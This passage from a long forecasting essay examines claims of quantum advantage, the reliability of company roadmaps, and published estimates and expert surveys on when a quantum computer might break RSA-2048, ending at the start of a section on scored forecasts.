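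In the 51-qubit version of the magnet experiment, two classical calculations on 12,888 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku began to disagree after about seven cycles of the force. At least one of them must have been wrong, but that doesn't prove the quantum result was right. Quantinuum's computers provide better evidence because they use trapped ions instead of superconducting circuits and matched IBM's results at selected points. A flaw in IBM's hardware would be unlikely to appear in Quantinuum's as well. Nobody repeated the full 74-qubit run on Quantinuum's computers, though, and the hardest results relied on a shortcut that its developers admit can introduce bias.

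Algorithmiq's five answers agreed to within 0.03, which shows that its noise correction is stable. But this comparison would not reveal an error common to all five settings, and the paper gives no limit on how far the answer could be from the true value.

The Chicago experiment has the strongest argument for trusting the output. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, by Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), starts from a circuit built entirely of Clifford gates, a family of quantum operations that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. The researchers could therefore measure the fidelity of the machine's output state, which is how close it came to the ideal state, with 1 being perfect. They then added T gates, which are not Clifford gates and make simulation much harder. They added them only where the circuit's error checks would work exactly as before, and calculated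 how much the change could reduce the fidelity. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they were 95 percent confident that the fidelity was at least 0.284.

This guarantee depends on assumptions about the noise, including that the T gates add none. That is plausible on IBM's chips, where the control software carries out a T gate by changing the timing of later pulses.

For a circuit with $t$ T gates, one family of simulation methods probably needs at least about $2^{0.228t}$ terms. The July circuit had 468 T gates, which gives

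$$2^{0.228 \times 468} \approx 10^{32}$$

terms, far too many for any computer. The quantum computer collected its samples in 16 minutes.

### Seventy qubits that detect errors

IBM said that the experiment used "70 logical qubits". As with Infleqtion's 30, the code could detect errors but not correct them, so the researchers discarded every run in which a check failed. They ran the circuit about 3.5 million times and kept 2,051 samples, or about one run in 1,700.

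Discarding runs is a reasonable way to collect samples in 16 minutes, but it becomes hopeless for longer calculations. If a circuit twice as large has twice as many chances to fail, the share of runs that pass is the square of the earlier share:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1700}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{2{,}900{,}000}$$

The same 3.5 million runs would then produce about one sample. With a circuit ten times as large, the chance that a run passes is about $10^{-32}$. IBM plans for Starling to run 100 million operations, about 41,000 times the 2,415 two-qubit operations in the Chicago circuit, so it will have to correct errors as they occur and continue the run. Martiel and colleagues write that error detection alone cannot be scaled up indefinitely.

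The T gates were also unusually easy to perform because they acted on physical qubits and required only a change in the control software. On fully fault-tolerant logical qubits, a T gate normally uses up a specially prepared quantum state, and making enough of these states is one of the main demands on the computer's resources. The experiment did reduce the effective error rate of its gates about tenfold, which is useful progress. PostQuantum sees no reason in any of the three papers to change estimates of when a quantum computer will break encryption.

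### A classical reply within weeks

In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) published a simulation of the July circuit in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They used the fact that the circuit's 70 qubits formed an open chain, in which each qubit interacted only with its neighbors.

A direct simulation follows all 70 qubits forward in time and must track $2^{70}$ numbers, about $10^{21}$. The three researchers instead worked along the chain from one end to the other. The circuit had 70 layers of two-qubit gates, but only every second layer had a gate across any given link, so about 35 gates crossed each link. Each of these gates at most doubles the amount of information the simulation has to carry across the link. The calculation therefore needed about $2^{35}$ numbers at a time, or 34 billion, which a group of modern graphics chips can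 hold.

The T gates made no difference to this method, because each acts on a single qubit and so never crosses a link. The estimate of $10^{32}$ terms was correct for a different way of simulating the circuit, but it did not apply to this one.

The simulation took about 159 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the work divides perfectly, 600 of those chips could finish in the 16 minutes that the quantum computer needed. The simulation also confirmed the fidelity that IBM and Chicago had estimated, but it showed that they had overestimated how hard the task was for ordinary computers.

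Martiel and colleagues then replaced the experiment. The revised paper has the same title but describes a circuit of 64 qubits joined in a ring, with 12 more qubits to detect errors, 73 layers and 314 T gates. Splitting a ring takes two cuts, so by the same reasoning the August method would have to carry about $2^{73}$ numbers, more than the $2^{64}$ of a direct simulation. The new circuit is smaller than the old one but apparently much harder to simulate. Its fidelity is also higher, at least 0.349.

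The revised paper adds Manabe, Gu and Pan as co-authors, so some of the people best able to find a faster classical method for the new circuit have presumably tried. The paper still leaves open the possibility that one exists. How to grade IBM's July announcement depends on which circuit it described, because the 70-qubit one no longer supports a claim of advantage, even though the paper with that title still claims it.

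### Ten thousand years, then two and a half days

Google made the most famous claim of quantum advantage in 2019, when it was still called quantum supremacy. Its Sycamore processor completed a sampling task in 200 seconds, and Google estimated that a supercomputer would need about 10,000 years. IBM replied that the supercomputer Summit could do the task in about 2.5 days by making better use of its storage.

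IBM never ran that simulation, and even by its estimate Sycamore was about 1,000 times as fast. But IBM's reply cut the estimated classical time by a factor of nearly 1.5 million without anyone building a new computer. Better algorithms later reduced the computation needed much further.

In 2023, IBM researchers measured properties of a 127-qubit system and described the experiment as evidence of "utility" at a scale too large for brute-force simulation. Within weeks, other scientists had reproduced the results on a laptop in less time than the quantum experiment took, according to Quantum Pirates' *IBM Quantum advantage*. The laptop simulation left out the many parts of the calculation that had almost no effect on the answer.

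In October 2025, the startup BlueQubit made a claim that seemed safer. It had designed circuits that each had one especially likely output, which it knew in advance, so anyone could check whether a computer had found it. A Quantinuum machine found the output in about two hours, and BlueQubit estimated that its classical method would take 3.2 million years. The check could confirm the quantum computer's answer but could not rule out a faster classical method, and by February 2026 new classical methods took between a few seconds and an hour.

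In March 2025, D-Wave claimed the first demonstration of quantum supremacy on a useful problem, the simulation of magnetic materials. It used an annealer, a machine that slowly changes the forces on its qubits instead of running a sequence of gates. Hernández (2026) reports in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* that a classical method was more accurate than a quantum annealer for some spin glasses, which are disordered magnets. This weakens a broad claim about such materials, but it doesn't refute the claim for every magnet D-Wave simulated, since others may be harder for classical methods.

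These examples are not a random sample, since claims become famous when someone overturns them. But Live Science's *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* says that ordinary computers eventually surpassed most of the earlier achievements. IBM physicist Abhinav Kandala told Live Science that he expected the back-and-forth to continue.

Estimates that a classical computer would need thousands or millions of years to do a task deserve particular suspicion. They describe how long a known method would take, but people often read them as the time any method would take. A forecaster could treat such a figure as provisional and ask how many specialists have tried to lower it, and for how long.

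### Judging the promise

The experts who commented on the July papers were mostly favorable but did not give a final verdict. Dominik Hangleiter of ETH Zurich said the Qedma and Algorithmiq papers claim only that their results seem hard to simulate, which he considered appropriate. Jens Eisert of the Free University of Berlin described advantage as a gradual process of building confidence. The tracker listed the results as active candidates. Quantum Pirates concluded that IBM had credible evidence of beating the classical methods tried so far.

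By November, the analyst Vellante (2026) had written in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* that IBM's goal for 2026 was "generally accepted as met". He wrote this three months after the classical reply to the first Chicago circuit.

IBM has probably kept the weaker version of its promise. The revised Chicago experiment is a demonstration run on an IBM computer, and the researchers' search found no practical classical method that could match it. The stronger version required the wider community to confirm verified cases by the end of 2026, but IBM never specified who belongs to that community or how it would confirm them. IBM's admirers can therefore cite Vellante as support, though the tracker's word "candidates" gives critics grounds to disagree.

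IBM needs only one of the three results to last. If each had a 40 percent chance of surviving two more years of attempts to match it, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78 percent. The real chance could be lower, because one new simulation technique might match several results at once.

IBM could have avoided much of this uncertainty in November 2025 by adding a waiting period to its prediction. It might have predicted that at least one result posted on the tracker before the end of 2026 would go 12 months without a classical method matching its accuracy for the same cost or less. BlueQubit's claim and the first Chicago circuit would both have failed that test. The answer would have come a year later, but both sides could have accepted it.

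The next goal is vaguer. Gambetta now wants to demonstrate "industry impact by 2028", provided companies and researchers collaborate. He has given no threshold for impact, and if there is none, IBM can say that they didn't collaborate enough. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, expects quantum computing to contribute measurably to the company's revenue and profit around 2028 or 2029. That forecast is easier to check, but as Quantum Pirates points out, IBM could sell a lot of computing time and advice before any customer gets a better result than an ordinary computer would give.

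### Why 27 out of 50 is not a success rate

Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones from 21 companies, of which 27 are delivered, 21 announced and two late. Companies have delivered 93 percent of the 29 milestones that are no longer open. Including the 21 open ones lowers the share to 54 percent, but this treats them as failures before their outcomes are known. The tracker may therefore not give forecasters the base rate they need.

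Neither figure measures how often companies keep their promises, because many of the listed successes were announced only once they had been achieved. The entries for Atom Computing, D-Wave and Google include seven delivered milestones, each with the date of the result as its announcement date. For example, Atom Computing's 1,180-qubit array has a target year of 2023 and an announcement date of October 24, 2023, the day the company revealed it had built the array. A company that tried to build such an array and failed would not appear on the list.

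If 20 of the 27 successes had entered the list this way, nine real promises with a known outcome would remain. Seven were kept and two were late, a success rate of 78 percent. With so few cases, adding two late ones would lower the rate to 64 percent.

Some open entries have no target date, so they can never be late. Examples are Google's planned computer with a million physical qubits and a Chinese company's goal of 100 logical qubits. One of the dated entries is about a security product from the internet company Cloudflare, not a quantum computer.

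The status "delivered" also covers very different things. Condor is marked delivered because IBM built it, and D-Wave's supremacy claim because the paper appeared in *Science*. The D-Wave entry is correct about publication, but a reader could easily think it means the claim has been confirmed.

Keenable's list of failed AI predictions has the opposite problem, because it includes only failures. To calculate a success rate, someone would have to save each company's roadmap on the day it is published, list its dated goals and check each one when it falls due. IBM would do well for 2020 to 2023, but its record would look worse if the 4,000-qubit system planned for 2025 were included.

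### DARPA's outside test

DARPA, the US military's research agency, may provide an independent measurement. It launched its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in 2024 to find out whether anyone can build an industrially useful fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2033. To count as useful, the computer must have a "computational value" that exceeds its cost.

The program has three stages, and IBM reached the last one in October (IBM, 2026). In Stage A, companies submitted a technical concept. In Stage B, they had to provide a full research plan, including the risks and how they would deal with them. In Stage C, DARPA's own team of experts tests the hardware.

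With DARPA's experts evaluating the work, IBM no longer judges its own progress, which removes a weakness its roadmap shares with OpenAI's goal of a research intern. The experts could find, for instance, that a chip works as advertised but the plan for linking hundreds of them doesn't. They can also compare several companies by the same rules. Atom Computing says it has reached Stage C too.

Gambetta said that IBM's selection "validates the strength" of its path to a fault-tolerant computer. The selection shows that DARPA found the plan good enough to test. That is some evidence in IBM's favor, but the tests are still to come. A forecaster who raises the odds of Starling in 2029 because of the selection should be ready to revise them when DARPA reports its results.

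DARPA's deadline is also four years after Starling's, and its standard is different. Starling could run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits in 2029, as IBM promised, and still not meet DARPA's standard because it costs more than its results are worth.

Even this standard needs more detail before it can settle a prediction cleanly. A machine that costs $80 million a year to run and brings in $100 million a year from customers would seem to pass, but some of those customers may be paying to gain experience or to impress investors. DARPA would have to decide whether value means what customers pay or what the answers are worth to them, and over how many years to spread the cost of building the machine.

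## When a quantum computer will break RSA-2048

Anyone can check whether a quantum computer has broken RSA-2048, while DARPA's experts may argue for years about whether one is worth what it costs. RSA encryption relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and in RSA-2048 that number has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. Anyone who finds the primes can publish them, and a phone can multiply them in a fraction of a second to check them. Predicting the date is much harder, because present machines are far too small and make far too many errors, and researchers keep lowering their estimates of how large the machine has to be.

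### What Shor's algorithm needs

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern in the remainders left when successive powers of a number $g$ are divided by the public number $N$. For $N = 15$ and $g = 2$, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, and so on, repeating every $r = 4$ steps. The power halfway through the cycle is $2^2 = 4$, and its neighbors, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. For at least half of the possible choices of $g$, the numbers $g^{r/2}-1$ and $g^{r/2}+1$ each share a factor with $N$, which an ordinary computer can find quickly.

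For a 2,048-bit number, the number of steps before the pattern repeats, $r$, may be hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer can hold all the relevant exponents in superposition, calculate the remainders together, and make the results interfere so that a measurement gives information about $r$. The repeated multiplication uses the most computing resources. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, note that an ordinary computer can do it for a single exponent in under a second. Qubits are so noisy that, with error correction, the same arithmetic takes many orders of magnitude more computing resources.

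*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) presents a detailed design for a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 and quantifies each requirement.

| Requirement | Gidney's design | A recent result |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | About 900,000 | About 1,000 on one chip |
| Errors in physical operations | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,250, with 98 qubits |
| Logical qubits | About 1,400, plus working space | 12 in an error-corrected calculation |
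| Errors in a logical qubit | 1 in $10^{15}$ rounds of checking | 1 in 200,000 |
| Reaction to measurements | Within 10 microseconds | Under 0.5 microseconds for IBM's decoder alone |
| Running time | Nine or ten runs of 12 hours | 16 minutes of very short runs |

Hardware already meets the requirement for physical errors, but only on a small machine. The 98 qubits belong to Quantinuum's Helios processor, which Aaronson described in November 2025. The 12 logical qubits come from an experiment by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the researchers used fault-tolerant components but did not show that the whole calculation was fault-tolerant.

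The gap is widest for logical errors. Gidney's machine has up to 1,600 logical qubits and checks each of them a million times a second for 12 hours. That makes about $7 \times 10^{13}$ chances for something to go wrong, so at his target error rate the chance of a clean run is

$$(1-10^{-15})^{6.9\times10^{13}} \approx 0.93$$

At the record rate that Hughes reported, one failure in 200,000 rounds, the same machine would make about 8,000 logical errors every second. Reaching the target requires a five-billion-fold improvement. Errors in the record-setting code fell about 12-fold with each step up in size, so nine more steps would be enough if the pattern continues ($12^9 \approx 5 \times 10^9$). Nobody has shown that it continues that far, and each step takes more physical qubits.

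Progress on one requirement can also make up for a lack of progress on another. If physical qubits have lower error rates, each logical qubit needs fewer physical qubits. Multiplying separate probabilities for each row of the table would therefore give too low a probability. Christiano criticized the ten steps to AGI for the same reason.

### A falling target

Gidney and Ekerå collected earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, which fell from 6.5 billion in 2009 to 170 million in 2019. Their own design needed 20 million qubits for eight hours. Six years later, Gidney reduced the number to under one million with the same assumptions about the hardware, but the calculation took about five days.

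Much of that saving came from doing the arithmetic in smaller pieces. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed that a quantum computer can work with remainders after division by thousands of small primes, so it never has to hold the full 2,048-bit result. Their version took two trillion Toffoli gates, the logic operations that use most of the computing resources. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion and also found a way to store idle logical qubits about three times as densely.

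He wrote that he saw no way to reduce the requirement by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the hardware, and within a year several teams had changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses codes that pack many logical qubits into one block but need connections between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms that lasers can move around during the calculation. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) spreads the work over six linked modules.

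The lowest estimate with a practical running time comes from the French company Alice & Bob. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22,593 of the company's cat qubits would be enough. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that very rarely flips between 0 and 1, so the computer mainly has to correct one other kind of error. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) assumes the same hardware as Gidney but improves the arithmetic.

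| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, connections to neighbors only |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer connections |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
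| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits that almost never flip |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | 997,192 | 2.66 days | As in 2019 |

The last row improves on Gidney's design by about 14 percent when both are timed Sharma and Lau's way. Their method gives 3.1 days for Gidney's design, so comparing the last row with "under a week" makes the gain look larger than it is.

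AI is now helping to reduce the resources a quantum computer would need to break RSA-2048. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to search for circuits that need fewer resources, and Sharma and Lau also worked with a team of AI agents. A forecaster who extrapolates only hardware progress leaves out these falling requirements.

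### How much the threshold moves the date

Suppose the largest quantum computer has 1,000 qubits today and the number doubles every year. The wait for a machine with $N^*$ qubits is then

$$t = \log_2\frac{N^*}{1000} \text{ years}$$

Counting from the end of 2026, that is 14.3 years for 20 million qubits (early 2041), 10 years for one million (the end of 2036) and 6.6 years for 100,000 (the middle of 2033). Gidney's 2025 paper brought the date forward by more than four years without any improvement in hardware.

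The starting point matters just as much. Cain and colleagues say the best working processors have a few hundred qubits at most, but mention an experiment that trapped 6,100 atoms without using them to calculate anything. If the number of qubits doubles every year, reaching a million takes about 13 years from the 98 qubits of Helios and a little over seven from the 6,100 atoms. If it doubles every two years, these waits are twice as long.

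The number of qubits needed could also keep falling. It dropped 20-fold between 2019 and 2025, halving about every 17 months. If it kept falling at that rate from one million while a 1,000-qubit machine doubled in size every year, the machine would be large enough in less than six years. But algorithms can't improve forever, and most of the reductions in 2026 came from assuming hardware that is harder to build.

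### Why counting qubits misleads

The smallest designs by Cain and colleagues need only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, roughly twice the number already trapped, but they would be extremely slow. Sharma and Lau estimate that two versions would take about 25 and 110 years to factor one 2,048-bit number. If the faster one were switched on in 2031, it would finish around 2056. Most news stories about "10,000 qubits" are therefore of little use for judging when RSA-2048 will fail.

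The number of qubits needed for the design by Webster and colleagues also depends on speed. They estimate under 100,000, assuming that each round of error checking takes a microsecond. If each round takes a millisecond, which is more typical of atoms, the design would need 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. That number drops to 2.7 million if the qubits make only a tenth as many errors.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper from Google, objects that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that its codes still lack thorough simulations and efficient decoders. Google's researchers think a machine with more qubits but only four connections per qubit is probably more feasible. Google builds machines of this simpler kind, so it has an interest in this view, but the objection about missing simulations is still fair.

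Cat qubits have a different weakness. The figure of 22,593 assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without flipping, and Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even two months would far exceed anything measured so far. If qubits went only an hour without flipping, the machine would need extra protection and about 45,000 qubits. That is still a small number, so a forecaster following this approach should watch the measured time between flips more closely than the size of the chips.

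Counting logical qubits is better but still unreliable, because some companies include qubits that detect errors but don't correct them, as Infleqtion did with its 30. A more informative number would be how many operations a machine can perform on its logical qubits before an operation fails, which needs to be in the billions for Shor's algorithm.

### What "28 to 49 percent" means

The Global Risk Institute in Canada has surveyed experts every year since 2019. It asks how likely somebody is to build, within periods ranging from five to 30 years, a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number in under 24 hours. In Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the average estimate from 26 experts was 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within 15.

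The range comes from the width of the survey's answer categories and is not a margin of error. Respondents choose a category, such as "neither likely nor unlikely", which covers 30 to 70 percent. The higher average uses the top of each category, and the lower one uses a pessimistic reading of the same answers (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*). If all 26 experts had agreed on the middle category, the range would still have been 30 to 70 percent.

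Ivezic (2026), in an analysis also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports enough of the answers to reconstruct how they were spread.

| Chance within ten years | Experts |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | 7 |
| About 5 to 30% | 6 |
| 30 to 70% | 7 |
| Above 70% | 6 |

The experts' average estimate is between about 28 percent, using the bottom of each of these categories, and about 49 percent, using the top, if the two most confident experts chose categories that start at 95 and 99 percent. The spread matters more than the average. Seven experts thought such a machine very unlikely by about 2035 and six thought it likely, so they can't all be well calibrated, and only a minority held a view near the average.

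The previous year's range was 19 to 34 percent, so the optimistic figure rose by 15 points in one year. Some of the rise may have come from changes in who answered. The panel shrank from 37 people in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. If the only change after 2024 had been that six experts who had chosen "below 5 percent" dropped out, the optimistic average would have risen from 34 to about 41 percent.

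The ten-year window also moves with each survey. An expert who has always believed in a 20 percent chance by 2029 and a 45 percent chance by 2035 would have answered 20 percent in 2019 and 45 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure was the highest so far for "within ten years", but Ivezic notes that experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 had given higher chances for the mid-2030s than those surveyed in 2025. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in between to the pandemic's effects on funding and research.

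Gidney's million-qubit machine would break RSA-2048 in five days. Most people would call that Q-Day, but it would not count in the survey because it exceeds the 24-hour limit. Of the six designs in the earlier table, only the one with 20 million qubits is fast enough. Newer designs can meet the limit if they use more qubits. Sharma and Lau estimate 16 hours with 3.2 million, and Pappalardo and colleagues estimate an hour and a quarter with about 611,000.

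The panel had no members based in China and few from companies building these machines. The experts also answered before the 2026 estimates came out. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks. Because the answers came from the experts, this interest affects the report's framing more than its numbers. The headline of Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* goes further than the report by giving only the top of the range, although the article gives both figures. It also applies the result to Bitcoin, which relies on a different kind of encryption that the survey did not ask about.

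### Metaculus's easier question

On Metaculus, the median forecast for when a quantum computer will factor one of the RSA challenge numbers has moved from 2052 to 2034. The rules require Shor's algorithm or something similar, but any number on the list counts, including the shortest, RSA-100, which has only 330 binary digits and which ordinary computers factored in 1991.

A shorter number is much easier for a quantum computer to factor too. In Gidney's design, going from 2,048 to 1,024 bits cuts the logical qubits from 1,399 to 742 and the Toffoli gates from 6.5 billion to 1.1 billion. A 330-bit number would need far fewer of both. The question could therefore resolve years before any machine threatens RSA-2048, so 2034 is not a median date for Q-Day. The Metaculus median is also compatible with the lower end of the expert survey, because the two forecasts are about different achievements.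 As in the survey, the 18-year shift reflects both changes of mind and changes in who took part.

### Aaronson's "live possibility"

Aaronson's remark of November 2025 would be much easier to satisfy than either of these, since factoring 15 fault-tolerantly before the 2028 election would be enough. When the physicist Chaoyang Lu asked him to guess the error rate, the number of logical qubits and the number to be factored, Aaronson declined, saying only that the numbers "will include 15".

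Like MEXC, other cryptocurrency sites read too much into the remark. They quoted it in stories about a possible disaster for Bitcoin's price, which doesn't follow from a quantum computer being able to factor 15.

Aaronson treated such a small calculation as important because he thinks the rest is "mostly a predictable matter of adding more fault-tolerant qubits and scaling up". Scaling still takes time. If factoring 15 this way used ten logical qubits, reaching Gidney's 1,400 would take about seven doublings.

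Physicists have factored 15 many times without fault tolerance, most recently in August 2026. *Demonstrating advantages of dynamic quantum circuits on a hybrid superconducting qubit-cavity processor* (2026) describes a run with all six suitable values of $g$ from 2 to 13, but the experiment would meet Aaronson's condition only if it corrected its errors throughout. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a fault-tolerant factoring of 15.

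If somebody does so before the election, whether Aaronson's prediction came true may depend on the meaning of "fully", a word he used in his explanation. A team could build its circuit from fault-tolerant parts and still be unable to show that the whole calculation was protected, as happened with the 12 logical qubits. Aaronson could avoid disagreement over this by saying now which operations must be error-corrected and whether a team may discard runs in which it detects an error.

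### Fifteen, twenty-one and a dog

Skeptics point out that quantum computers have factored only very small numbers. According to *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025), IBM researchers factored 15 in 2001 with seven qubits in a liquid, and another group factored 21 with photons in 2012. Going from 15 to 21 adds about half a binary digit. In *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, Cook (2025) calculated that at half a digit per decade, quantum computers would reach 1,024-bit keys in 20,000 years. If the number of digits grows exponentially instead, Cook's estimate for RSA-2048 is more than 500 years.

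Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, mocked the larger claims by matching them with a computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog. They argue that researchers have often picked numbers that are easy to factor. For example, a number whose two prime factors are very close together can be factored easily without a quantum computer. The square root of 10,403 is just under 102, and $102^2 - 10{,}403 = 1$, so the factors are $102 - 1$ and $102 + 1$. Real RSA keys use primes that are much further apart. In other experiments, an ordinary computer first transformed the problem into one that a quantum device could solve.

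Even the largest number that a quantum computer has legitimately factored is in dispute. Schneier (2025), in *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, gives 35 as the largest that Gutmann and Neuhaus accept, while Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, doesn't accept even 21. Several early experiments used simplified circuits, and people disagree about how much simplification is fair when the experimenters already know the answer.

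Gidney replies to the skeptics that 15 is an unusually easy case. A circuit for Shor's algorithm multiplies by $g$, $g^2$, $g^4$, $g^8$ and so on. Every one of these from $g^4$ onward leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, and multiplying by 1 takes no work. For 21 and $g = 2$, the remainders are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and so on, so every multiplication takes work. Hackaday's *Why Haven’t Quantum Computers Factored 21 Yet?* (2026) reports that the 2001 circuit for 15 had 21 two-qubit gates, while one for 21 would have 2,405, or 115 times as many.

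The number of gates needed to factor a large number grows roughly with the cube of the number's length, so in Gidney and Ekerå's design a number twice as long takes about seven times as many gates. Hackaday mistakenly infers exponential growth from the jump in gates between factoring 15 and factoring 21, but that jump happens only once.

This reply refutes Cook's extrapolation, which he did not offer as a serious forecast. Until error correction works well, a machine can run only short circuits, and the factoring record will hardly move. Once it works well, the record could jump from two-digit numbers to very long ones within a few years. The small records are therefore weak evidence about Q-Day, though they do show that nobody has yet demonstrated the long, reliable calculation that breaking RSA requires.

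Gidney himself gave the skeptics a better argument. In a comment on Aaronson's December 2025 post, he described a Google experiment in which errors stopped falling at about one in a million because of rare bursts, probably from cosmic rays. A change in the chip's design lowered that floor to about one in ten billion. An earlier, noisier test would not have revealed the problem. The target of $10^{-15}$ is another 100,000 times lower, so similar problems could still appear.

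He added a forecast that others can score. He will consider the skeptics beaten when basic logical operations fail only about once in $10^{12}$ times, and he put the chance that at least one group achieves this before 2030 at more than 90 percent. The forecast concerns the weakest link in the chain and lacks only a rule for who confirms the measurement.

Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate test between toy problems and RSA-2048. A quantum computer would solve a related 512-bit problem, on which some websites' security depended as recently as 2015. The calculation needs about 208 logical qubits, and they estimate it would take 21 minutes on 6,656 cat qubits. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, so success would not break anything new, but it would exercise every part of the larger calculation. Forecasters should bring their date for RSA-2048 forward much more after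 a machine passes this test than after another factoring of 15.

### Mosca's inequality and the official deadlines

People who protect secrets have to act long before they know the date, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a suitable machine exists. Michele Mosca, who also runs the expert survey, reduced the problem to three numbers. Let $X$ be how many years the data must stay secret, $Y$ how many years it will take to switch to encryption that resists quantum computers, and $Z$ how many years remain until Q-Day. There is a problem if

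$$X + Y > Z$$

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years, and switching to quantum-resistant encryption will take five. Records sent just before the switch is complete must stay private until 15 years from now, so they are at risk if a quantum computer can break RSA-2048 before then. The survey's experts put the chance of such a computer existing within 15 years at 51 to 70 percent.

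The chance that the hospital's own records will be exposed is lower than 51 to 70 percent, because somebody would need to have recorded the messages and the first machines will be slow. At five days per key, a single machine could break about 73 keys a year, and its owner would probably start with governments and banks. An organization can use the inequality to work out when it can no longer rule out the danger, but not to estimate how likely it is to be a target.

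Governments have set deadlines for the switch, which people often mistake for forecasts. A draft by NIST, the US standards institute, would discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Ivezic reports that Canada wants its most important federal systems to switch by the end of 2031 and the European Union wants operators of critical infrastructure to finish by the end of 2030. Allianz's *Cracking finance* gives some of these dates right after the survey's 28 to 49 percent, so a hurried reader could conclude that regulators expect Q-Day in 2030.

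Gidney supports the NIST dates but doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030. He would rather not have security depend on slow progress, which is reasonable even if an attack is unlikely. As a rough example, if switching in time costs an organization $10 million and a successful attack would cost it $200 million, switching is worth the money whenever the chance of such an attack is above 5 percent. An official could therefore set a 2030 deadline while being more than 90 percent sure that no such machine will exist by then, and the deadline would not be a failed prediction if none did.

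### If nobody announces it

All the dates so far concern machines the public would hear about. In the Global Risk Institute's survey, 22 experts also considered secret research by governments, companies or criminals. Most thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more, and 27 percent said more than three.

An intelligence agency with a quantum computer that could break RSA-2048 would have good reason to keep it secret, because the machine's value would depend on other people continuing to use RSA. Britain kept its success against the German Enigma cipher secret until the 1970s. Use of the machine could go unnoticed, since calculating a private key from a public one leaves no trace on the victim's computer. Hiding its construction would be harder, because a machine with a million qubits needs rare equipment and many specialists, whose disappearance from conferences and journals might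 attract attention.

The published estimates could also leave out results that researchers keep secret. Aaronson compared the situation with March 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out how much uranium a bomb would need and sent the answer to the military instead of a journal. Researchers have kept publishing in 2026, but that doesn't rule out somebody holding back a better result. If the papers stop, a forecaster won't know whether progress has stalled or become secret.

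A public demonstration will give only the latest possible date for Q-Day. If a company publishes the factors of a 2,048-bit number in June 2034, every question about public demonstrations can resolve that day. But an agency might have secretly had the same ability since 2032, so a bet on the date of Q-Day itself could stay unresolved until the agency opens its archives.

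## Forecasts that were scored: surveys, tournaments and yearly lists

A bet on Q-Day may not be settled until an agency opens its archives, but researchers have collected many forecasts about technology that resolved within a few years. When hundreds of people answer the same questions in advance, nobody can later pick out only the answers that look clever or foolish.

Philip Tetlock, who helped popularize the clairvoyant test for question wording, did much to establish this method. He collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades and found that they did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) mentions this result as a reason to doubt AI experts too. Some people do much better than the experts Tetlock studied. His team found superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy, through a forecasting tournament that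 the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

But most of those questions closed within about a year. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the experts he had studied earlier fell toward chance by about five years out. A superforecaster's record is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust their date for AGI.

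### The Persuasion Tournament

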